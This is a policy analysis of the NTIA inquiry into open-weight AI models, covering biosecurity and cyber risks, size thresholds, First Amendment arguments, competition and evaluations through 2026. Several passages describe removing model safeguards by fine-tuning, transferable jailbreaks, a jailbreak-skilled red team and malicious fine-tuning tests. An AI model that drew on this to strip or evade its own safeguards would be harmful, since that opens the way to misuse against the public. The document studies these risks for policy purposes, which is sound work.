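OpenAI gave NTIA an example of this advantage. With Microsoft, it had found and disrupted several government-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argued that this would have been impossible with public weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. Because the hackers had used closed models, NTIA also concluded that adversaries might do so even when open ones are available.

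Both points are sound. The case shows that keeping weights private allows a developer to respond after misuse begins. It does not show how many other groups escaped detection, or how much the response achieved, since the detected groups could have moved to an open model or another company's service.

### Open weights and safety research

Commenters also argued that restricting open weights would make AI less safe by making it harder to study. IBM told NTIA that without access to a model's weights, some safety evaluations would be "severely limited in their effectiveness." The Center for Democracy & Technology pointed to research on how models work internally, on security, and on watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content.

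EleutherAI cited researchers at Google who had studied how language models memorize parts of their training data, which can cause harm if, for example, a model reveals private information. Although Google has its own models, the researchers wrote in an early version of their paper that the work would have been impossible without EleutherAI's public release of its GPT-Neo models and their training dataset. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that closed models can hinder scientific research, because developers regularly retire old versions, which prevents others from repeating experiments, and safety filters can interfere with research on subjects such as toxic speech.

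But the Google researchers needed the training data as well as the weights. Kapoor and colleagues also note that researchers need both to study how bias passes from data into a model. Many open-weight developers publish no training data, so their releases may not have the same benefits as EleutherAI's.

Barrett replied that developers could support outside research without publishing the weights by giving independent researchers safe and protected access. RAND agreed that open weights help outsiders find flaws but said controlled access could provide many of the same benefits with less risk. The Johns Hopkins center also thought outside experts could test closed systems.

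This alternative depends on how much access the developer allows. A company might let researchers send questions to a model but not examine or change it, and it could also refuse access to its critics. In biology, small laboratories build many of the tools. CSET noted that many academic researchers lack the time, money and infrastructure to run a controlled online service, while posting a file requires much less.

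Research on open models can also help attackers. NTIA observed that a method for bypassing Llama 2's safeguards also worked on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. It listed this as a risk of open weights, but also cited a paper on such transferable attacks as an example of valuable research with open models. Developers can use the findings to strengthen closed models, but they cannot apply the fixes to copies of an open model that other people have already downloaded.

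The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency distinguished harms that a model's deployers do not want from harms they intend. For an unwanted harm, such as a security flaw in software at a power company, more outside scrutiny helps because the company wants to find and fix the flaw. Someone using a model for an attack has no wish to install a better safeguard. The research benefits of openness are therefore strongest for accidental harms, while the argument about removable safeguards is strongest for deliberate ones.

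### Attempts at more durable safeguards

NTIA's 2024 report mentioned a possible technical solution, which is to weaken a model's ability to produce dangerous information before publishing the weights. If the knowledge is gone, removing the model's refusals will not restore it. But NTIA acknowledged that researchers knew little about how well different safeguards worked compared with one another, and that closed models might still be significantly better protected.

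Later work has changed how researchers judge such safeguards. Toh and Jain argue that an open model's safeguards should be judged by whether they survive deliberate attempts to train them away, not just by whether the published version behaves well. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to open models trained on genetic sequences.

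Safeguards can also fail without an attacker. Özcan and colleagues describe a study in which users adapting a model for their own purposes accidentally weakened its safety training. Standard tests often failed to reveal the problem. A business that downloads a well-tested model and trains it on its own documents therefore needs to retest its version for safety, though it may lack the expertise and have no reason to suspect a problem.

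Some researchers are paying more attention to the data used to train biological models. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) emphasize that a model's capabilities, including those that raise biosecurity concerns, are closely tied to the kind of data it learns from. The Johns Hopkins center had recognized the importance of data when it warned about Evo, and assumed that anyone who wanted to do the missing training could obtain the data. Controlling access to the most dangerous datasets could make that training harder even after the weights are public, but it would do much less about data that people have already downloaded.

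## NTIA commenters on policy: definitions, restrictions and free speech

Policy proposals to NTIA ranged from letting developers publish any model to keeping the weights of the most dangerous ones private. Commenters' positions were hard to predict from the work they did. OpenAI sold access to closed models but did not ask for special rules on open ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which worried about pandemics, advised against export controls for the time being.

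### Proposals, from free release to limits

Databricks took the most permissive position, opposing limits even on the most advanced models. In a passage NTIA quotes, it wrote that the biggest risks it saw were those a ban would create, including risks to science, competition and productivity. Databricks had a direct interest, since it released its own open-weight model, DBRX, on the day comments closed. The Center for Data Innovation also opposed restrictions and urged US officials to defend open models internationally.

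GitHub (2024) found no case for restricting current kinds of models. It wanted regulators to focus on finished AI systems and their uses, because a model's effects depend on the software around it and on what the user intends. It asked NIST and AISI to explain which capabilities and performance levels might count against open release, and to support free test suites so that small developers could check their own models. For fundamentally new kinds of models, it suggested that developers consider a staged release. This advice makes sense only if some future model could be too dangerous to publish, so GitHub was closer to the cautious commenters than its opposition to restrictions suggests.

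OpenAI (2024) proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more should assess them for catastrophic risks before release and reduce any high risk they find, whether they plan to publish the weights or offer an API. Developers of cheaper models would be exempt, because those models seemed much less likely to be dangerous and the tests could use up much of a small budget. It also recommended that testers of an open model try fine-tuning it for harmful purposes, as an attacker might.

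This rule would apply equally to open and closed models but would constrain open ones more. OpenAI acknowledged that open developers may be unable to respond to a bad test result by adding safeguards, and that making a release safer might mean strengthening society's defenses first. Its examples included giving critical infrastructure operators early access to a model and improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. An open developer could wait a long time for such defenses, most of which it does not control. The rule would have required little change from OpenAI, which already tested its models this way.

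Anthony Barrett wanted every developer planning an open release to begin with a protected one and publish the weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm. OpenAI had tried something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing increasingly large versions and then the full weights once it had seen no significant misuse. But a trial through an API mostly shows how people misuse a model while its safeguards are on and the developer is watching, which may be a poor guide to what they would do with the weights. RAND and the Transformative Futures Institute, another research group, presented API access as an alternative to publication.

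Organizations focused on catastrophic risks disagreed about how soon to act. The Center for AI Policy wanted to keep the weights of high-risk models from becoming public. The Johns Hopkins center wanted the government to prepare export controls on open models with dangerous biological capabilities, but not to impose them yet. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024), from CNAS, suggested that the United States might encourage the spread of models "near or slightly ahead of Chinese equivalents" and discourage the spread of its most advanced ones.

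NTIA quotes several other commenters, mainly on how to judge open models. Google called the models' benefits "profound" but warned that they could accelerate harms such as deepfakes and disinformation. Hugging Face thought the risks of open models were mostly similar to those of other software and depended on context, which favors rules about particular uses. The Future of Life Institute stressed that systems described as open differ in their risks and benefits, which favors rules that vary with the degree of access. Meta relied on marginal risk, and EleutherAI on the benefits for safety research. Mozilla warned policymakers not to ignore how much remained unknown about AI's benefits.

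NTIA lists several legal forms that a limit on open weights could take: bans on publication, export controls, licenses for companies that receive weights, mandatory staged release and government approval before a release. Officials would have to decide which models each one covers, and commenters disagreed about how.

### What counts as "widely available"

GitHub argued that posting a model does not by itself make it widely available, because "the default state is obscurity" for anything on the public internet. Other developers have to discover the model, perhaps through a link on social media or a popular app that uses it. GitHub doubted that any single measure of availability would work and suggested looking at several signs of adoption, including the number of software projects that depend on the model. This approach would rule out the fixed thresholds of 10,000 or 1 million recipients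 that NTIA had floated.

This is a good point about harms that grow with the number of users, such as fake intimate images, because an image model that almost nobody has found will produce few of them. Obscurity offers much less protection against a biological attack, since one capable group could be enough and would be motivated to search. An obscure model can also become popular quickly, and by then it is too late to recall the copies. Elsewhere in its comment, GitHub itself rejected "security through obscurity" as a defense against malicious use.

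NTIA avoided the counting problem by defining an open foundation model as one whose weights the developer has "released openly to the public," through downloads or other means. This definition covers a model that anyone could download, even if few people do. It probably excludes weights shared only with vetted laboratories, however many there are.

The definition also matters for export law. US export rules generally do not apply to "published" software and technology. GitHub asked NTIA and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, to make sure that open models qualify for this exemption. The rules would then not cover a fully public model, but a developer who sent the same weights privately to one foreign laboratory might need a license. The export controls that the Johns Hopkins center wanted the government to prepare would probably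 have required changing this exemption.

GitHub also distinguished publicly available models from open-source ones, whose licenses let anyone use, modify and share them for any purpose. Some popular licenses, including Meta's for Llama 2, restrict certain commercial uses. GitHub argued that such terms do not deter malicious users but reduce the benefits for everyone else. A definition based on licenses would therefore help in deciding which models to subsidize, but not which are dangerous.

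### Whether thresholds find the dangerous models

The order's two thresholds, "tens of billions" of parameters for the definition and 10^26 training operations for reporting, are easy to check before a release. NTIA gave an example of how quickly the parameter threshold had become outdated. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, is too small to meet the definition, but it outperformed Llama 2 70B, which is large enough, on a number of benchmarks. Meta released the smaller model in April 2024, nine months after the larger one.

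The example is much stronger evidence against counting parameters than against counting operations. Meta trained the smaller model on far more text. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, the two models took similar amounts of computation:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training operations | "Tens of billions" of parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | Yes |
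| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | About 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No |

Both estimates are below 1 percent of the reporting threshold, so a rule based on operations would have treated the models the same. The benchmarks measured general abilities, so they show that a small model can be more capable than a large one but not that either was dangerous.

Counting operations also has problems, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of computation, and small specialized models can be harmful. Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator with about 3 billion parameters, is well below the order's minimum size, although people used open image models of this kind to make sexual images of real people without their consent.

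OpenAI's cost threshold would also become outdated. NTIA cites the former chief executive of Mosaic, an AI company, who observed that the cost of training a model of a given capability falls to about a quarter each year. At that rate, a model that costs $400 million to train would cost $25 million two years later, so a threshold fixed at several hundred million dollars would soon stop covering the capabilities it covered at first.

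Lowering the threshold every year would solve this problem but create another. NTIA pointed out that a rule could become impossible to enforce if a very large number of people could train the models it covers. Thresholds work best when dangerous capabilities are expensive to develop, and gradually fail as they get cheaper.

Supporters of thresholds can reply that a rough number is useful for choosing which models to examine. NTIA accepted that use, but also wanted officials to consider a model's training data, the kinds of information it processes and its performance on particular tasks. GitHub asked for clarity about which tasks and levels of performance make a model "dual-use" under the order. Testing for specific dangerous abilities is more direct than counting parameters, but someone has to develop the tests and run them before release.

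### What hosting services should check

Hosting services could run such tests or require developers to submit results. GitHub, which reported more than 100 million developers on its platform, instead said that it requires content to be lawful and allows dual-use material for research and education. It restricts access when it finds abuse or malicious intent, and it would not host a model fine-tuned for malicious ends.

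These rules would cover a model that its creator advertises as a tool for writing malware, but probably not an equally capable general-purpose model from a company with good intentions. NTIA asked about hosting models that fail safety standards partly to address the second case, since a model can fail those standards whatever its developer intended.

In 2024, hosts had few suitable tests. GitHub noted that there were no openly available methods for evaluating the dual-use risks that worried governments. Leading developers had published some of their test suites, but not the ones they used to justify possible restrictions on open models. A mandatory check would therefore have made hosts depend on the government or on private companies that might compete with the developers whose models the hosts were checking.

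Checks would not stop a determined developer, who could release the weights through a torrent as Mistral did. They could still reduce casual misuse, because most people are likely to use the most convenient site.

NTIA considered a narrower duty, under which the government would decide which weights to restrict and require platforms to keep them off their sites. Platforms would not have to judge which weights are dangerous. They could easily find exact copies, but fine-tuning and quantization change the numbers in the file, so altered versions would be harder to recognize.

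GitHub wanted officials to look more closely at services that let people without technical skill use a model, especially to make deepfakes. It argued that few people know how to modify a model for harmful purposes, more can run one, and far more can use a finished app. This argument directs attention away from GitHub, which does not run models for its visitors. It is convincing for fake intimate images, which almost anyone can make with a "nudifying" app, but less so for skilled attackers, who can work with the weights themselves.

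### Free speech and the source-code cases

Some restrictions might be unconstitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing, and several commenters argued that it protects the publication of weights. The Center for Democracy & Technology devoted about eight pages of its comment to the subject.

The argument draws on lawsuits from the 1990s over encryption software. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, the instructions programmers write and read, but US export rules required a license. In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the code was expressive and that the licensing requirement violated the First Amendment. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

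Writing for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argued in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)* that this protection extends to weights. They compared weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, because both communicate information to a computer. Mozilla was more tentative, writing that "a similar argument could be made" about sharing information on weights.

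A weakness in the argument is that weights are more like object code than source code. The Bernstein panel relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and it left the status of object code undecided. Nobody can read weights in the same way, and Withers described what a neural network learns as "certainly not human-readable." Nobody writes weights line by line either, since a computer sets them during training. Bernstein is also a weak precedent because the appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court reached a new decision.

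Supporters of First Amendment protection for weights could answer that nobody can read a digital music file either, yet the song it contains is protected. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work, so publishing them can convey scientific information. But judges could reasonably treat weights differently from a music file, because the file contains a work that somebody composed, while a model produces new text that its developer never wrote or chose.

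Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to restrict them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for defeating DVD copy protection was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. NTIA similarly expected fewer legal challenges to a restriction based on a model's demonstrated ability to evade human control than to one based on expressive activity. A restriction on models that explain how to make a pathogen would be a harder case, because the dangerous output is text.

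NTIA also cites a Lawfare article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, published about a week after comments closed, which denies that there is a general First Amendment right to distribute weights. G.S. Hans, another law professor, told NTIA that companies might use Bernstein to challenge export restrictions, and that transparency and content moderation requirements could also face challenges. Companies might therefore go to court even over milder measures, such as mandatory disclosure of test results.

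The source-code cases are a good reason to write any restriction narrowly and base it on evidence about what a model can do. But they do not establish a right to publish every model, and the analogy between source code and model weights is weakest when nobody can interpret the weights.

### Open weights and market power

Many commenters opposed restrictions because they expected open weights to make the AI industry more competitive. Training a leading model is very expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing, so the few companies that can afford training could come to dominate. Published weights let others skip this expense. Chilson and Whitehair argued that sharing weights would help people who would otherwise be "priced out" of building their own AI systems. A start-up could adapt a published model for legal research and spend its money on making a better product.

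Mozilla added that open models make it easier to change suppliers. A business that builds a product around one company's API may have to rebuild much of the product to switch. A business that has the weights can move the same model to another cloud provider, and the model's developer cannot cut off its access.

But competitors need more than model weights. Stanford HAI expected open models to increase competition among companies that build products with AI, but not in the highly concentrated markets for computing and specialized chips. The American Civil Liberties Union and its cosigners warned that open models would increase competition only if someone could host them at sufficient scale. The large cloud companies had no obligation to host them and might favor their own models.

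Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, argued in *Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024) that open weights, together with commercially available data and public computing resources, would enable many new developers to train models. Public support for computing would have to be very large to match private investment. NTIA noted that Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024 alone, compared with the $2.6 billion over six years that planners had requested for a national AI research resource.

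Openness can also be temporary. The American Civil Liberties Union and its cosigners warned that large developers might benefit from outsiders' work on their models and later stop publishing. Withers gave the example of Mistral, which had published the weights of its earlier flagship models but offered Mistral Large only through online services, including through a partnership with Microsoft. Its customers could keep the older weights but had no right to the next version.

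Supporters and critics were often describing different markets. Open weights can help many start-ups compete to sell AI products even while a few companies supply the computing power for all of them. Competition is therefore a strong argument against broad restrictions, but a weaker one against restricting only the few most capable models, which small companies may be unable to run on their own hardware. Such a restriction would still hurt companies that could rent the necessary computers.

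### Limits when other countries release anyway

GitHub argued that a US restriction on open model weights would reduce lawful use in the United States without preventing the misuse of models from abroad. Government-supported teams in China and the United Arab Emirates had already published models with more than 100 billion parameters. The Center for Data Innovation expected restrictions to reduce US competitiveness, and NTIA said they could drive investment and talent to more permissive countries.

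Withers replied that US models were then the most advanced, so countries with weaker models gained the most from downloading them. US export controls on advanced chips were meant to make it harder for China to train large models. Downloading American weights let Chinese companies obtain models they might not have been able to train themselves. Leading Chinese laboratories had also copied the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to build their own with similar performance.

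RAND suggested approaching the dispute by asking which foreign developers could re-create an equally capable model. A US restriction would accomplish little if several could do so within weeks, but it might give governments valuable time if none could do so for two years.

The best open-weight models are now Chinese. For any capability those models already have, the argument that a US restriction would be futile is therefore much stronger than it was in 2024. The restriction would remove an American alternative while leaving the capability available for download. Even the strategy Withers suggested would now let US developers publish models as good as the Chinese ones or slightly better.

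A restriction could still delay the spread of capabilities that only closed US models have. The delay would probably last months, or less if Chinese developers could match those capabilities sooner on their own. A few months' delay might justify a restriction if the capability could help someone start a pandemic and governments used the time to prepare, but it would hardly justify one for ordinary improvements in writing or programming.

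The change also casts doubt on some of the 2024 predictions about competition. Opponents of restrictions warned that restrictions would weaken the US position, but the United States lost its lead in open models without a federal ban on publishing weights. NTIA had suggested that the availability of US open models might discourage other countries from investing in their own, but it did not discourage China. Leaving developers free to publish was not enough to keep the lead, though this does not vindicate restrictions, since a ban might have made the US position worse.

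American openness did not necessarily cause the Chinese lead either. Chinese companies learned from Llama, but Withers noted that knowledge of a model's design and training can matter for longer than its weights, and American companies had also published much of that knowledge in research papers. Those papers would have been available even if the Llama weights had stayed private.

NTIA also hoped that wide use of US open models would help the country set international norms and promote democratic values. By the same reasoning, China may now gain influence as developers around the world build on its models. This strengthens the case for helping US companies and universities produce competitive open models, which would require money and computing power as well as permission to publish.

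International agreement has become harder for the same reason. RAND called coordination with foreign partners "critical" to managing the risks, and GitHub wanted the United States to prioritize working with the European Union, the United Kingdom and other countries' AI safety institutes. An agreement on release standards that left out China would now leave out the developers of the best open-weight models.

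## How NTIA's July 2024 report weighed risks and benefits

NTIA had to turn this disagreement into advice to the president. In its July 2024 report, it counted only marginal risks and benefits, and it set three conditions for them:

1. The risk or benefit differs in size between dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and those without.
2. It is greater for dual-use foundation models than for other technologies, such as search engines, and than for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
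3. It comes from models whose weights will become widely available in the future, over and above those already published.

### The test applied to an example

Suppose that testers ask groups of amateurs to break into a practice computer network. Each group gets a different kind of help. A developer is about to publish a new model, and one group has a copy with the safeguards removed. The results here are invented:

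| Help available | Share who break in |
|---|---|
| Search engines and existing hacking tools | 10% |
| AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters | 12% |
| Best closed model, with its safeguards | 15% |
| Best open-weight model already published | 20% |
| New open-weight model, safeguards removed | 30% |

The new model meets the first condition because its success rate is double that of the best closed model. If amateurs could easily jailbreak the closed model and also reach 30 percent, the danger would be just as real but not marginal. The new model meets the second condition because it beats search engines by 20 percentage points and small AI models by 18.

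For the third condition, the baseline is the 20 percent that amateurs can already achieve using published weights. A ban on publishing the new model could therefore prevent at most the remaining 10 points, since nobody can recall weights already published.

NTIA did not say how large a difference has to be. When it discussed restrictions, it asked whether future models would present "substantially greater" marginal risks or benefits than existing open ones. The conditions limit which benefits count as well as which risks. For example, a hospital that wants to keep its records private can already run an older open-weight model, so a new model's benefit is only what it does better than the older one.

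### The rising baseline

The third condition works less well when developers publish one model after another. Suppose each new model in the example raises the success rate by 3 points. Ten releases would then raise it from 20 to 50 percent. An agency that compares each model only with the one before it may never find a reason to act, even if it would have objected to a single 30-point increase.

NTIA anticipated part of this objection. It wrote that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe open model, and that the risks of both open and closed models need managing. The principle is sound, but NTIA did not explain how an agency should count small increases in risk that add up.

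A better defense is that the third condition matters mainly for policies that restrict weights. Officials considering other measures, such as helping companies fix their software, can count the full 50 percent. For restrictions, they could measure every release against the models available on a fixed date, or they could set an absolute limit, though a US limit would achieve little once a foreign developer exceeded it.

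The rising baseline makes the benefits of each release look small, as well as the risks. It still favors publication in practice, because NTIA wanted "significant evidence of risk" before any restriction on access, so a developer may publish when both look small.

NTIA also conceded that evidence for restrictions might appear only after developers had released the dangerous models, whether open or closed. Researchers mostly study released models, so their results help establish the baseline but provide little information about the next model, which the third condition concerns.

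NTIA treated the leading closed models as an early warning of what open models would be able to do, because it expected open ones to show similar capabilities "within months or years." That is a wide range for planning. The method also fails for biological design tools, since many of the best were open from the start.

### CBRN weapons and the RAND study

NTIA distinguished language models, which mostly repeat existing information, from biological design tools, which might create new information. It also noted that designing a pathogen or chemical may not be the hardest part of making a weapon, since producing it takes expertise and laboratory equipment.

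NTIA's strongest factual claim was that no current models, "proprietary or widely available, offer uplift on these tasks" compared with information on the internet. The endnote cites no supporting study and mentions only a possible counterexample, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Elsewhere in the same discussion, NTIA called the comparison between open models, closed models and search engines "unclear" and cited RAND's study of biological attacks.

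That study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), compared 12 teams of three researchers who posed as attackers. There were four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult and one about a private military company. For each, one team had only the internet, another also had a chatbot called "LLM A," and a third had the internet and "LLM B." The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per person, to write an attack plan.

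Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their scores in person and then scored again. Mouton and colleagues calculated each plan's overall "viability" as the square root of the product of its biology and operations scores, which penalizes lopsided plans. One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, so its viability was √(4.50 × 1.25), or about 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

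| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both chatbot groups together (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these differences meets that threshold. No plan came close to 7, where the "satisfactory" range began.

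Mouton and colleagues ran three extra teams on one scenario. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Two teams with little knowledge of biology or chatbots scored only 2.12 and 1.25, despite having a chatbot. A team skilled at jailbreaking scored 5.24, the highest of all, but fewer experts judged its plan, and they did so without the usual discussion, which had lowered other teams' scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed this team's success in biology to careful reading of scientific papers.

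The study is good evidence that the chatbots of summer 2023 did not transform this kind of planning, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the overall effect of about −1.2 to +0.8 points, so the study could have missed a gain of almost a point. Walsh (2024), in an article that discusses the study's limitations, quotes RAND's researchers as drawing a stronger conclusion than their data support, that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group.

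Another problem with the study, for NTIA's purposes, was that it tested chatbots whose safeguards were at least partly working. LLM A refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the internet. Someone with a model's weights could train it to stop refusing, so the question about open weights was what people could do without those safeguards.

### Cyberattacks

NTIA said the marginal cyber risk of open models was unclear. It thought that in the near term they might add most to the risk from phishing and other ways of tricking people. It cited an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected any near-term help with finding and exploiting software flaws to go to hackers who were already capable.

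NTIA's evidence of actual misuse was thin. The agency cited a news report, based on work by the security company CrowdStrike, that criminals had used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. In the main text NTIA wrote that the model "may have helped," but in an endnote it stated as fact that the model had helped. Either way, the case does not establish that the criminals needed an open model. NTIA also cited experiments in which closed models hacked websites on their own, which better indicated what open models might soon do.

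Open models can help defenders too, because an organization can train one to detect attacks without sending sensitive data to another company. NTIA's example was Security-BERT, which is too small to count as a dual-use foundation model.

### Sexual abuse imagery

The clearest added risk NTIA found was from AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. It concluded that open models posed a greater risk here than either closed models or older technology. Realistic fakes used to require time and skill with photo-editing software. With an open image model, an offender needed only a set of pictures for fine-tuning, while the provider of a closed model could block the request.

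The child-protection group Thorn told NTIA that offenders were already using open models to sexualize ordinary photos of children, including for extortion. NTIA also cited researchers who had documented an increase in such material, and warned that the volume could overwhelm the police and online platforms. Closed models were also misused, and one produced the fake images of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024.

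But the image models responsible were too small to count as dual-use foundation models, and NTIA knew of no open image generator with more than 10 billion parameters. Restrictions on dual-use foundation models would therefore have done little to prevent the harm that NTIA documented best. Under a strict reading of the second condition, a harm that small models cause just as easily is not marginal. NTIA avoided this problem by extrapolating from small models to larger ones.

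NTIA was less sure about political fakes. The robocall that imitated Biden's voice in January 2024 came from a proprietary tool, and NTIA thought current open models might not make the problem substantially worse. It also cited researchers who argue that distributing disinformation is harder than producing it.

### Geopolitics, competition and research

NTIA worried that rival countries could use American weights for military and intelligence work, including in places with poor network connections, though it described the marginal effect on foreign military research as unknown. It also expected open models to strengthen ties with partners that supported them, such as South Korea, France and Poland.

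This analysis assumed that many American open models were better than most closed models built elsewhere. China's embrace of open-weight models has since been narrowing its gap with the United States, according to researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

On competition, NTIA largely agreed with Stanford HAI that open weights would do more to help companies that build AI products than to change the market for the most advanced models. It warned that a large number of products could make the industry look more competitive than it was, while a few companies controlled the computing power and skilled staff.

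NTIA also thought that open models could reduce the risk that many services would depend on the same few systems and share their failures. But an open model could create the same dependence if it became popular enough.

NTIA considered access to weights necessary for most useful outside testing, but not enough for a full audit, which may also need data and source code. Developers of open models also have a disadvantage in improving them, because they generally cannot see how people use the models, while closed developers can learn from their users' conversations.

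### The verdict

NTIA did not conclude that the risks outweighed the benefits, or the reverse. It wrote that models were changing too fast and that extrapolating from current ones was too difficult. It also left the narrower trade-offs undecided, such as whether open models help cyber attackers more than defenders. It found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate.

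This was a fair reading of the evidence in most areas, but in practice it favored release, because developers could keep publishing weights while the question was unresolved. Better evidence might not have settled the question. NTIA offered no way to compare a likely, moderate benefit, such as cheaper software for start-ups, with a small chance of a catastrophe, so two officials could agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether to allow a release.

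### Closed models in 2025 and 2026

NTIA's claim that no model helped with CBRN weapons beyond what the internet already offered applied to the models of July 2024. Leading developers no longer assume this of their closed models. In 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that carries out tasks online, as "High" capability in biology, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). A model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful additional help in creating known biological threats. A developer can take this step as a precaution, so the decision does not prove that ChatGPT Agent gave such help.

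*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, criticizes safety assessments for relying on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people supposedly cannot learn from instructions. It describes a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The case only somewhat weakens NTIA's point that laboratory work is a barrier, because making explosives is different from making viruses and one success is weak evidence of how many others would fail.

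Later tests cover more than factual recall. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation that measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own, with harmless organisms as stand-ins. SecureBio's independent assessment, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), found that the model was highly capable in biology but showed no distinct jump over earlier models.

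SecureBio also found that an early version without its outer filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the outer filters.

In August 2025, OpenAI's researchers still placed leading models well below the High level on cybersecurity. That judgment is now out of date for the best closed models. By 2026, developers in their reports and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States treated a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

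### Open-weight models in 2025 and 2026

Evaluations of open-weight models have been more reassuring, though most available results come from developers assessing their own releases, with some from CAISI. Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible through "malicious fine-tuning." It trained the model on hacking exercises and, with access to a web browser, on tasks related to creating biological threats. Even then, the model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below High in biology. This is a much better test of open release than RAND's because it accounts for what a determined user could do to the weights.

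Meta's Code World Model, a system for programming, did no better than similar open models on chemical and biological tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that publishing the model was unlikely to increase the risk of catastrophe. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, the company's first open-weight model, refused or steered away from 88.9 percent of harmful requests and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Those figures apply only to the model as published, and not to copies fine-tuned to stop refusing.

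The reports on gpt-oss and Code World Model show how the baseline rises. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Alibaba (Qwen), and the later comparison for Code World Model included gpt-oss. Finding that a model is no worse than its predecessors helps in judging that release, but it cannot show whether the whole group has become dangerous.

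OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 comes closer to answering that question, because the company had rated o3 against a set level of danger and not just against other models. But such ratings depend on the quality of the tests, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes misuse evaluation as methodologically immature and often opaque. Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by only months, so they may already match the general ability of the closed models that first caused alarm in 2025. However, comparisons with other open models cannot show whether they also match those closed models in biology.

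## NTIA's recommendation to monitor, and how far it was followed

NTIA could not say whether open models did more harm than good, but it still had to advise the president on policy. It considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring. The government has since left publication unrestricted and tested some open-weight models, but it appears not to have set in advance the thresholds that NTIA's plan depended on.

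### The three options

Restrictions could make it harder for malicious people to adapt a model, such as one trained on biological data, and could keep rival governments from building on American work. NTIA weighed these benefits against the loss of outside scrutiny, slower research on safety and bias, and the risk that developers would move abroad. It expected narrow restrictions to have smaller drawbacks than broad ones, but a badly drawn rule could miss the danger altogether. The order's size threshold, for example, would not cover the small image models that produce child sexual abuse material. A US rule would also leave the risk in place if other capable countries kept publishing weights.

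Monitoring would give the government time to hire staff, learn how the models work and aim any later response at a specific risk, while the public kept the benefits of open weights. Its main drawback would be cost, because AI affects the work of many agencies and each would need people who could follow it. Companies would also have to supply information, which could burden small firms and expose trade secrets. NTIA warned that if the government monitored badly, it could spend a lot of money without reducing the risks much.

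NTIA considered two ways to accept or promote openness. The government could decline to intervene and rely on developers to find and reduce risks, or it could support open models with subsidies, purchasing rules and favorable regulation. Either approach would put little regulatory burden on developers. NTIA thought active encouragement might also help academic researchers regain some of the ground they had lost to private companies. But it expected either approach to limit the government's ability to understand or prepare for new risks, and thought incentives for openness could make many of the risks worse.

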